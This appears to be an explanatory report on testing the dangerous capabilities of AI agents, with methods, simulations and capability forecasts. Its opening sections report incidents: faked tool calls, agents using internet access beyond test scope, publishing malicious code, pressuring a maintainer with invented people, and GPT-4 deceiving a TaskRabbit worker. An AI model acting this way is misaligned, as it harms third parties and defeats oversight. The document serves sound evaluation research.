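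Most transcripts of the incident are missing some activity, and about 7% contain faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes METR found were small experiments. There was too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, which made errors that METR sometimes took a while to notice.

### Internet access at AISI

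At AISI, agents misused access that the testers had deliberately given them. In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

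AISI had treated the internet mainly as a source of software, but Mythos 5 also used it to create accounts, hide where its traffic came from and contact strangers. One agent also left accounts and instructions publicly online, where later agents found and used them.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, so checking only the sandbox would have found nothing wrong. AISI admits it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A better model can do more with the same connection, so evaluators have to review what the model could do with each tool and type of access whenever the model changes, even if the set-up stays the same.

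Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in one of 35 runs. These numbers don't give a reliable rate for either model, because accounts left by one agent made things easier for the next.

Anthropic had similar problems in its own tests. In four incidents, it told models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In one, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried and failed to find a way to pay for one, then found a free email service that didn't require a number. It used the new address to publish a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

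### People who supply the missing hands

People can do things for a system that software can't, including physical tasks. In the Alignment Research Center's early tests of GPT-4, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. According to OpenAI's system card, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

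That was one small and harmless-looking job. Mythos 5 asked a person responsible for checking code for something riskier, and failed. An agent also needs money to hire people, and Mythos 5 couldn't find any when it tried to get a phone number. Neither example involved physical work, but asking a stranger to post a parcel or plug in a device takes much the same steps. A dangerous project would need many such jobs, and some of them would require skill or make the worker suspicious.

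An agent doesn't have to hire or deceive anybody if the person using it wants the same result. In biology, Righetti and colleagues point to early projects in which AI plans the experiments and people do the laboratory work. The danger depends on how much skill the person needs.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. These findings are less worrying than they sound next to the null result of Active Site's trial, because a workable plan still has to be carried out, and the finding that novices can succeed doesn't show how many would have succeeded without a model. People can probably substitute for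 a missing robot arm better in simple jobs than in jobs that require practised manual skill.

### Were these settings too unusual to count?

All three organisations had removed safeguards and told agents to hack something, and some of the tasks had no legitimate solution. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents have been rare at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it could often reach real systems, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to.

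In some of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the test even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the impossible tasks don't explain everything either.

The models' own explanations make it harder to predict what they would do elsewhere. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's test in simulation and found that the model's justifications for this were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other developers, and advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

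The unusual settings are a much weaker objection when estimating what a system *could* obtain. Anyone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can run it without the developer's filters. Poor isolation also seems fairly common. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all misjudged what their agents could reach, although all three employ computer security specialists. AISI then misconfigured a router on Zero Energy. An estimate that assumes perfect isolation relies on something these teams repeatedly failed to achieve.

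Newer models may take such opportunities less often. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. However, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Even at 30%, a company that runs many agents would have little protection. If each of ten agents in that position independently had a 30% chance of taking the harmful action, the probability that at least one would take it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the agents can also communicate, as they did at OpenAI, all of them may be able to use what one discovers.

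## How can an ability be tested before the tool is granted?

The surest way to learn what a model can do with a tool is to give it the tool, but this can be risky. When AISI gave agents access to the open internet in July 2026, one tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Other tools, such as a fully automated laboratory, may not exist yet. Evaluators need a substitute when a tool is too risky to connect or is not yet available.

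### Simulated services and networks

A simulation keeps the model, scaffold and task the same and replaces the outside world with a copy. *AgentCanary* (2026), for example, runs agents in an isolated Linux environment with its own web, mail and business services, which follow the conventions and data formats of real ones.

This can show whether an agent can carry out a long series of actions and recover from mistakes, and how far it gets if it doesn't finish. On UK AISI's 32-step company network, agents with 10 million tokens completed an average of 1.7 steps with GPT-4o (August 2024) and 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best run in that study reached 22 steps, so an evaluator who counted only completed attacks would have scored every run zero.

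An option that takes fewer resources is to have a second language model simulate the tool's replies. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models do this without extended reasoning. Each model was given the current state of a system, an action and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and the new state. The models almost always predicted the state correctly when the action left it unchanged, but when the action changed it, the best model got the new state exactly right only 23% of the time.

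These errors often didn't show in the replies. When an action should have changed at least three items and the models got the state wrong, four of them still gave a perfectly correct reply 50–64% of the time. Suppose an agent pays for a server, and the simulator confirms the payment but doesn't reduce the balance. The agent can then spend the same money twice, and the test overstates its ability. If the simulator instead loses its record of the server, that error makes the agent's next step fail.

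Simulated tools written as ordinary code are easier to check. *MCP-Persona* (2026) used 50 recorded interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of them failures, to compare simulated tools with the real ones. Tools simulated from the documentation alone returned generic error messages where the real service returned specific error codes. An agent could use those codes to correct its mistakes, so a crude simulation can also make a model look less capable than it is.

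### A person who carries out the instructions

A person can stand in for a robot arm or a bank account by doing what the model asks and reporting what happened. SecureBio's laboratory test of o4-mini worked partly this way, with an assistant who told the model what each container held. A human stand-in lets evaluators see whether the model's instructions are complete, in a workable order, and good enough to fix things after a failure.

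The main danger in having a person carry out the model's instructions is that the person supplies skill without meaning to. A trained biologist who reads "warm the cells" knows what temperature to use, and may notice that a liquid has turned cloudy when a beginner would not. The test then overstates what the model could do with a robot or an unskilled helper. Evaluators can limit this by telling the helper to follow instructions literally and never make suggestions, and by recording every departure from those rules. They can also give the same instructions to an expert and a beginner and compare the results.

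People are also slow, so they have time for fewer attempts than a machine would, which can make the model look worse.

### A tool that is always right

Evaluators can simulate a tool that works better than any existing one. They work out the correct results beforehand and return them when the model calls the tool. If the model uses the tool and still fails, the cause is probably something other than the tool's quality.

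In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on arithmetic word problems padded with distracting text. It scored 52% with a working calculator and 89% with one that returned the answer to the whole problem. The second score overstates what the model could do with a better calculator, because no calculator can work out which calculation a word problem calls for.

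Testing a model with an ideal tool doesn't give a safe upper limit on its performance. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82% when the calculator gave it the answer but 91% with no tools, because the procedure for calling the tool lowered its score more than the correct answer raised it.

Making the tool perfect at one narrow job is more informative. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) does this for planning problems, using existing software to calculate, for example, which state an action leads to. But this works only if evaluators can calculate the correct output, and they can't do that for a protein that no laboratory has made. In such cases, they have to use problems with known answers and hide the answers from the agent, as RAND's researchers did with EVEscape.

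### Starting the model partway through

Evaluators can also complete the dangerous step themselves and start the agent just after it. For example, they can give the agent a login to a network it would otherwise have to break into. The model and its tools stay the same for the remaining steps.

The starting point must include both the state of the computer and what the agent remembers. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on training agents to use computers, describes checkpoints that save both. In its example, an agent has updated a record and prepared a report, and several copies of the agent then try different ways to export the report as a PDF.

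Starting a test from a prepared state can inflate the result, because the state may be tidier than anything the agent would have left for itself. It can also lower the result by leaving out things the agent would have learned along the way, such as where a company keeps its passwords.

An agent's own notes can make a large difference to how well it performs. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied agents that exploit software flaws and periodically summarise their progress. When a DeepSeek model wrote in its summary that a goal was impossible, it went on to reach that goal 10.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% in runs without such a judgement. Some of the difference may arise because agents judge goals impossible in runs that are already going badly. Still, a test that starts with notes free of such judgements would miss any harm the judgements do.

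Starting a test partway through a task is realistic for some threats. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model built on another's progress in attacking a system, which saved time and money.

### Four steps, one of them blocked

Several prepared starts together make up the *milestone method*, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Evaluators divide a task into steps that the agent must complete in order, and test each step from a point where the earlier ones are done. They then multiply:

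P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂|M₁) × P(M₃|M₂) × …

where P(M₂|M₁) is the probability of passing the second milestone after passing the first.

Evaluators need fewer runs if they test each step of a task separately. If an agent passes each of four steps 30% of the time, it completes the whole task in 0.8% of attempts, and 100 full attempts have a 44% chance of producing no successes. With 100 attempts at each step, evaluators would see about 30 successes per step.

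Suppose the task is to set up a copy of the agent on a rented server. (*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, explored agents' ability to copy themselves, among other abilities.) The evaluators won't give the agent money, so they rent the server themselves and give the agent the login.

| Step | Can the agent attempt it? | Success rate |
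|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the set-up program | Yes | 80% |
| 2. Pay for a server | No | Supplied |
| 3. Install the program on the server | Yes | 50% |
| 4. Make it survive a restart | Yes | 60% |

Without the evaluators' help, the agent succeeds 0% of the time. If the evaluators supply step 2, its estimated success rate is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%. If the agent manages to pay in only 70% of attempts at a simulated shop, the estimate for an agent with money falls to about 17%.

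The 24% estimate is based on the assumption that how the agent passes one step has no effect on the next. Suppose half of all servers run an operating system the agent knows well. On those servers, it has a 90% chance of passing each of steps 3 and 4. On the others, its chances are 10% and 30%. The averages are still 50% and 60%, but in a real attempt the agent uses the same server for both steps. It therefore passes both 42% of the time (½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.3) instead of 30%, and the estimate for the whole task should be 34%.

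Dependence can also lower the estimate. If the agent usually installs the program by a shortcut that doesn't survive a restart, it might pass step 4 only 20% of the time when it continues from its own work. The right estimate is then 8%.

The formula holds in both cases because it uses the probability that the agent completes step 4 once it has passed step 3. Evaluators can measure that by starting step 4 from the agent's own successful attempts at step 3. They can't do this for the step after the blocked one, because nobody has seen what kind of server the agent would have chosen and paid for.

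*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which one hidden factor determines whether every step succeeds. Suppose the factor is favourable in 10% of deployments, and that every step succeeds in those deployments and fails in the rest. Four steps tested separately would each succeed 10% of the time, and multiplying those rates would give a one in 10,000 chance of completing the task, when the true probability would be 10%.

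Recording how far agents get in full attempts doesn't separate these effects. *RangeFactory* (2026), which builds simulated networks for agents to attack, calculates how often agents that reach one machine go on to reach a later one. It points out that a low rate could mean the later machine is harder to break into or that the agent lost track of its work. Telling these explanations apart would take extra runs from a standard starting point.

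Some abilities don't form a chain. *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four areas, including obtaining resources and copying a model's weights, and tests them with 86 tasks. The five models it tested succeeded on many components but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. Multiplying the 86 success rates would not give the chance of self-replication, because an agent wouldn't need to do every task.

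### Putting a price on an expert's help

If the agent never passes a milestone, the product is zero, which gives little information about how close it came. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed *expert best-of-N*. Each time the agent has to act, the model writes N possible continuations, and software ranks them by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress.

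The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model needed. Choosing number i costs log₂(i(i+1)) bits of information, and the estimated probability of success without help is

P(task) ≈ ∏ 1/(iⱼ(iⱼ+1)),

where iⱼ is the position of the choice at step j. If the expert picks the first continuation, then the third, then the second, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144. The help comes to about 7.2 bits.

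The method doesn't need milestones, and it can uncover a rare but effective approach that ordinary runs would probably miss. But the formula halves the estimate at each step even when the model's first choice is fine, so an agent that takes 20 easy steps with no real help gets an estimate of about one in a million.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that no table can convert a task's bit count into a success rate. Adding enough trivial steps to an easy task raises its bit count to that of a hard task, although the agent still nearly always succeeds at the easy one.

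### Ten tasks with known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on tasks that agents could sometimes complete, to compare the estimates with the real success rate. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. They ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times, starting later milestones from the agent's own successes. For expert best-of-N, they made three runs per task with 16 continuations at each step.

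The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task (Højmark and colleagues) | Right final answer, % | All milestones in order, % | Milestone estimate, % | Expert estimate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96 | 96 | 95.2 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 95 | 73 | 76.9 | 5.5 |
| Freon volume | 91 | 58 | 55.6 | 0.2 |
| Scavenger hunt | 79 | 46 | 39.2 | 0.4 |
| Debugging a program | 40 | 30 | 36.4 | 5.0 |
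| Editing a script | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The milestone method worked well when success meant passing every milestone in order. The true success rate fell inside its 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. Agents sometimes reach the right answer by a route the evaluators did not plan for, and the method does not count those successes. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, so the error would probably be larger on open-ended work.

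The expert estimates bore little relation to the true rates. They were too low on every task, even though the researchers left failed expert runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates.

Both methods are meant to estimate rare successes, but most of these tasks were fairly easy for the agents. On the hardest task, the milestone estimate was a tenth of the in-order rate, although that rate comes from a single success in 100 runs. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about very rare abilities, but it does give good reason not to treat either estimate as an upper limit.

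### Newer ways to estimate rare successes

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing *weighted ensemble sampling* from physics, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since applied it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their program starts many responses and pauses them at intervals. It copies the ones that look promising, drops some of the others, and adjusts each response's weight so that the total stays the same.

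Suppose two promising responses together carry 2% of the weight. The program might replace them with 20 copies that carry 0.1% each. If three copies end in the rare event, they add 0.3% to the estimate. A poor guess about which responses are promising makes the estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average. This method also avoids the main fault of milestones, which was that they ruled out some routes in advance.

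*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters a copy of the model so that it produces the rare event more often. It then multiplies each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Expert best-of-N gets this correction wrong. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

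Neither method is ready for dangerous-capability evaluations of large agents. Liu, Didier and colleagues worked on tasks such as estimating how often a model writes a toxic story. Yang and colleagues used two models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters. To use weighted ensembles with an agent, evaluators would have to copy its whole working environment at each pause, much as *NorthCUA* does. Both methods also estimate how often a model does something with the tools it has, so evaluators would still need a substitute for the missing tool.

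Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues examine what evaluators can conclude when an agent fails every milestone test. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The strength of the conclusion depends on how much progress an agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, evaluators can claim with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, they can make the same claim for only 10 attempts.

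An agent attacking a network often keeps its progress, because a stolen password usually still works after the next step fails. Even the limit of 10 assumes that the agent has no alternative route and that its chance of success at each step is no higher in deployment than from the prepared starting points. The tests don't check either assumption.

### Turning tools on and off together

Testing each tool separately can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose an agent trying to rent a server has these success rates:

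| | No payment account | Payment account |
|---|---|---|
| **No web access** | 2% | 3% |
| **Web access** | 4% | 50% |

Web access alone adds 2 points to the 2% baseline and the account alone adds 1, so an evaluator who tested each separately would predict 5% with both. The actual figure is 50%. The 45-point difference (50 − 4 − 3 + 2) is the *interaction* between the two.

Removing tools one at a time can also mislead. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well in Claude Code when either the file-editing tools or the command line was removed. Suppose an agent scores 61% with both, 60% with only the command line, 58% with only the file editor and 5% with neither. Removing either tool lowers the score by at most 3 points, but removing both lowers it by 56.

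A *factorial design* detects both patterns by testing every combination of tools, which takes 2ᵏ conditions for k tools. If a tool is too dangerous to grant, a simulation, a human helper or an ideal tool can take its place. The model, tasks and token budget should stay the same throughout, and so should the scaffold unless it is one of the factors being tested. *LogicHunter* (2026), a bug-finding agent, did poorly with tool access alone and depended on several parts of its scaffold working together.

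It also helps to test the model with a dummy tool that accepts calls but returns nothing useful. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues added the parts of tool use one at a time, and Qwen3-4B scored 85% when it reasoned without tools, 31% with a dummy tool and 52% with a working calculator. The procedure for using the calculator lowered the score by 54 points, and the calculator's results raised it by 21. Without the dummy test, an evaluator would see only the net loss of 33 points. Better training could remove much of the loss from the procedure, so the 21-point gain is more relevant to estimating what future models could do.

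Interactions take many runs to measure. With success rates near 50% and 100 runs in each of four conditions, the standard error of the interaction is 10 points. Bringing it down to 5 points takes 400 runs per condition, or 1,600 in total.

Five tools can be switched on or off in 32 combinations. Testing a well-chosen set of 16 is enough to estimate the effect of every tool and every pair, if combinations of three or more have no extra effect. That is a poor assumption for an attack that needs four tools at once. Evaluators should therefore always include a test with all five tools on and, if the agent succeeds, remove tools until it fails.

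### Tests that look like tests

All these substitutes differ from the real thing. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that artificial environments are often simplified and cover a narrow range of situations, so agents that do well in them may struggle with real tasks. RAND wants hacking tests to include active defenders for a similar reason. Simplification can also make a model look less able than it is, since a simulated network such as Zero Energy lacks some of a real network's weak points.

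A model may also notice that it is being tested. If it then holds back, the result understates its ability. It may instead act more freely, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of evaluations limits what its alignment tests show, and that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators may therefore have more trouble telling from Astra's reasoning whether it suspected a test.

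Evaluators can partly measure how a simulation's lack of realism affects results by using a harmless version of the task. For example, they could have an agent order stationery from a real shop and a simulated one, then compare the success rates. If it succeeds 60% of the time in the real shop and 40% in the simulation, the simulation probably understates the agent's ability to buy other things too. Correcting for this gap assumes that the model behaves the same way when the purchase is dangerous, but it may not if it recognises dangerous requests as likely tests.

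## Can trends predict what the next tools will unlock?

Evaluators can build a stand-in for a missing tool only if they know which tool is missing. But a developer releasing a model also wants to know what people will get out of it a year later, with scaffolds and tools that nobody has built yet. The developer can't test the model with those, and the records of gains from past scaffolds and tools come from other models, mostly weaker ones. Anyone forecasting from those records has to assume either that the new model will gain about as much as the old ones did, or that gains change with a model's ability in some regular way.

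### A few abilities behind many scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for such a regularity in existing models. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted averages that capture most of the variation in a table of numbers. One average, roughly a general ability score, captured nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding two more, which put most weight on reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

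An *observational scaling law* uses these few scores to predict performance on a harder task. If S is a model's list of ability scores, C its training compute and p its success rate on the harder task, then

S ≈ θ · log C + ν

log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ β · S + α.

The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. β and α are the same for all families, so forecasters can use the second equation alone for a model whose training compute is secret, since S comes from its test scores.

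The second equation describes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in which equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. A step that raises a success rate from 50% to 73% would raise a rate of 5% to only 12%, and a rate of 95% to 98%.

Ruan and colleagues tried this on two agent benchmarks. They held back the best tenth of the models, fitted the curve to the rest, and accurately predicted the scores of the models they had held back. But those were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, and only GPT-4 on the other.

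They ran a larger test of added techniques, fitting one curve to models answering school mathematics questions directly and another to the same models reasoning step by step. The distance between the curves is the predicted gain from step-by-step reasoning. Curves fitted to 47 models, none trained with more compute than the small Llama-2 7B, predicted the results of 30 larger models well. As models became more capable, the gain from step-by-step reasoning grew much more than the gain from taking a vote among five answers.

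This predicts what a known technique will add to a future model. Evaluators often need to predict what a new technique will add to a model they already have, and they can't draw the second curve until somebody has tried the technique on a range of models. But Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models were enough, so evaluators could try a risky new tool on a dozen weak models and estimate what it would add to a strong one before connecting the two.

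### From a release date to an agent's score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast how the best agents of the following year would score on benchmarks. Each method starts from either training compute or release date, and predicts the benchmark score either directly or through a general ability score. The general score is either Ruan and colleagues' first component or a model's *Elo rating* on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

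The two-step method first fits a straight line from the release date t to the general score z, then a sigmoid from z to the success rate p:

z = a·t + b

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(c·z + d))).

They fitted the line only to models at the frontier, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten, and the sigmoid to all models.

To check the methods, they sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They then predicted each later group by fitting each method to all the groups before it. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models across six non-agent benchmarks.

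| Error in percentage points (Pimpale and colleagues) | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They chose the route from date to Elo, although it came second, because Elo ratings were public for nearly all frontier models. The errors are weak evidence of how well it would work for agents a year ahead, since some of the test periods lasted only two months.

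Elo also predicts agent ability only roughly. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same rating (1285 and 1284), but GPT-4o solved 21% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33%.

For the agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with Bash, Python and a file editor, and stopped each attempt at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. They used these results for a "low-elicitation" forecast, then added the best scores on public leaderboards for a "high-elicitation" forecast. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

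The high-elicitation forecast therefore includes progress in scaffolds as well as in models, and implicitly assumes that both will continue at the same pace. It can't separate the two because nearly every leaderboard entry used a different scaffold.

### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts were for January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025.

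| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; experts score 1) | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high, and the low-elicitation forecast was much further off. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports results for current models in one plain scaffold, where the best scored 76.8%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between plain and elaborate scaffolds, but the gap between the best scores was about 4. By then, models in a plain scaffold could do most of what had required an elaborate one in 2024.

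The low-elicitation forecast put the score at 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028, which implies that the odds of success would grow about 2.8-fold per year. The actual odds grew more than sixfold in about 14 months, as the score rose from 34% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 76.8%. Some of that growth may be due to a better plain scaffold, since the two tests used different ones.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows Claude Opus 5 scoring 97.0% with the plain mini-SWE-agent scaffold by September 2026, at least 16 months before the forecast date for reaching 90%. The high-elicitation forecast was much closer. Its best guess for reaching 90% was March 2026, and Steel.dev lists Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, at 93.9%.

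However, these scores may not mean what they meant in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could also reproduce the published fix or exact wording of some problems.

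If Vals AI ran all 500 problems with the original tests, a score of 97% means Claude Opus 5 failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Perhaps a good enough model can pass despite many of the faults, or perhaps the model had memorized what the tests required. A forecaster who fits a curve to the scores will count these passes as progress in programming either way.

Both Cybench forecasts were too low. *Section 3*, an online copy of part of an Anthropic system card, reports scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, but on only 35 of the 40 challenges. Even if Opus 4.6 had failed all five missing challenges, it would have scored 87.5%. Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for when a model would reach 90% began in April 2026, and Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the result probably fell outside that interval.

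Testing methods may account for some of this. TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at just 55%. Opus 4.5 is stronger and slightly newer, but that may not explain the whole difference.

The RE-Bench result covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, so a model that averaged 1.13 on those five tasks and scored 0 on the other two would average 5 × 1.13/7, or 0.81, which is still above the forecast of 0.73 but below the expert level. Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to reach the expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval spans nearly eight years, so the actual date is likely to fall within it, but it is too wide to be much use for planning.

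People did not do much better. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast from 421 people was 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench, so they made the same two mistakes. Their median forecast for RE-Bench, 1.1, was very close. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports another overestimate for SWE-bench Verified, with 85% predicted for mid-2025 and 74.5% achieved.

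The forecasts were most likely too low because nearly all the data behind them came from models without reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1. Pimpale and colleagues gave this reason in advance. Epoch AI estimates that its general index of capabilities has risen by 14 points per year since September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without such training, so a line fitted mainly to the older models was bound to be too flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

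### Predicting agents from cheaper tests

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates how an existing model would score on an agent benchmark from its results on 100 ordinary questions, without running the full benchmark. For each benchmark, the researchers chose questions on which models' scores best tracked their agent scores, then fitted a regression. They tested the method on four agent benchmarks by leaving out each of 14 models in turn and predicting its scores. The average error was 3.8 points, and the predictions cost less than 1% as much as the full tests.

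The 2.1-point error on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than it looks. The ten best models in Willison's list scored between 70.0% and 76.8%, so guessing their average for all ten would be off by about 2 points. Eight of those models were also in Song and colleagues' set, though scores in the full set probably varied more. The rank correlation of 0.67 better measures how well the method tells models apart.

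The choice of questions is also a reason for caution. Of the 100 questions used to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 tested visual understanding and 7 tested writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already write code, so coding questions no longer separate them. But the link between visual understanding and fixing bugs is only a correlation. If a developer trained its next model heavily as a coding agent and did nothing to improve its vision, the prediction would probably be too low. All the agent scores also came from a single scaffold, so the method can't predict what a different scaffold would add.

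Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, come closer to that problem. They give every model m, scaffold s and task j a number and add them up:

P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ),

where σ is the sigmoid, θₘ and θₛ are the abilities of the model and the scaffold, and βⱼ is the difficulty of the task. Suppose a model with ability 1 attempts a task of difficulty 1. In a scaffold with ability 0.5, its chance of success is σ(0.5), or 62%. In a scaffold with ability 1.5, it is 82%. Nobody has to have run that model in the better scaffold, as long as other models have used it.

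Ge and colleagues tested this on model-scaffold pairs held out of the data. Given one success and one failure on SWE-bench Verified, the method gave the success the higher probability 93% of the time. A baseline using only each task's average success rate did so 85% of the time, and a version of the method that had seen all the data did so 95% of the time. The method can therefore predict fairly well how an existing scaffold will affect a model it has not been paired with, but it cannot predict the effect of a scaffold that no model has used.

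Prediction can also start earlier, before a model has any training as an agent. *APTBench (2025)* tests models straight after their initial training on skills such as planning a bug fix, and reports that the scores correlate closely with the finished models' performance on SWE-bench Verified. A developer could use these scores as an early warning.

Long agent runs are expensive, so *EarlyEval (2026)* predicts how a run will end and stops it early. This cut the number of steps by 13–26% on three benchmarks. The saving hardly seems worthwhile for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an early prediction is likely to miss a rare success that comes late in a long run.

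### What a model gains after its release

The most direct evidence would come from rerunning the same tasks on an old model each year with the best scaffold then available. Evaluators have done parts of this, with mixed results.

In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. Their scores improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The models had not changed, so the old scores had understated what they could do. Because Epoch AI made several changes at once, the results don't show which ones mattered.

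In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 existing models using new tasks and new testing software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. METR left out 19 of the 33 models it had estimates for, partly because some were no longer available and others needed major changes to the way they call tools. Anyone who wants to measure gains over several years will have the same problem unless developers keep old models running.

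Sometimes a new scaffold barely helps. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review (2026)* tested three successive releases of one company's scaffold on 43 requests for new software features, using the same generation of model, Claude Opus 4.5. The releases improved the planning stages and the guidance on using tools, but each fully completed only one of the 43 requests. With so few successes, the true completion rate for any of them could be as high as 12%, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

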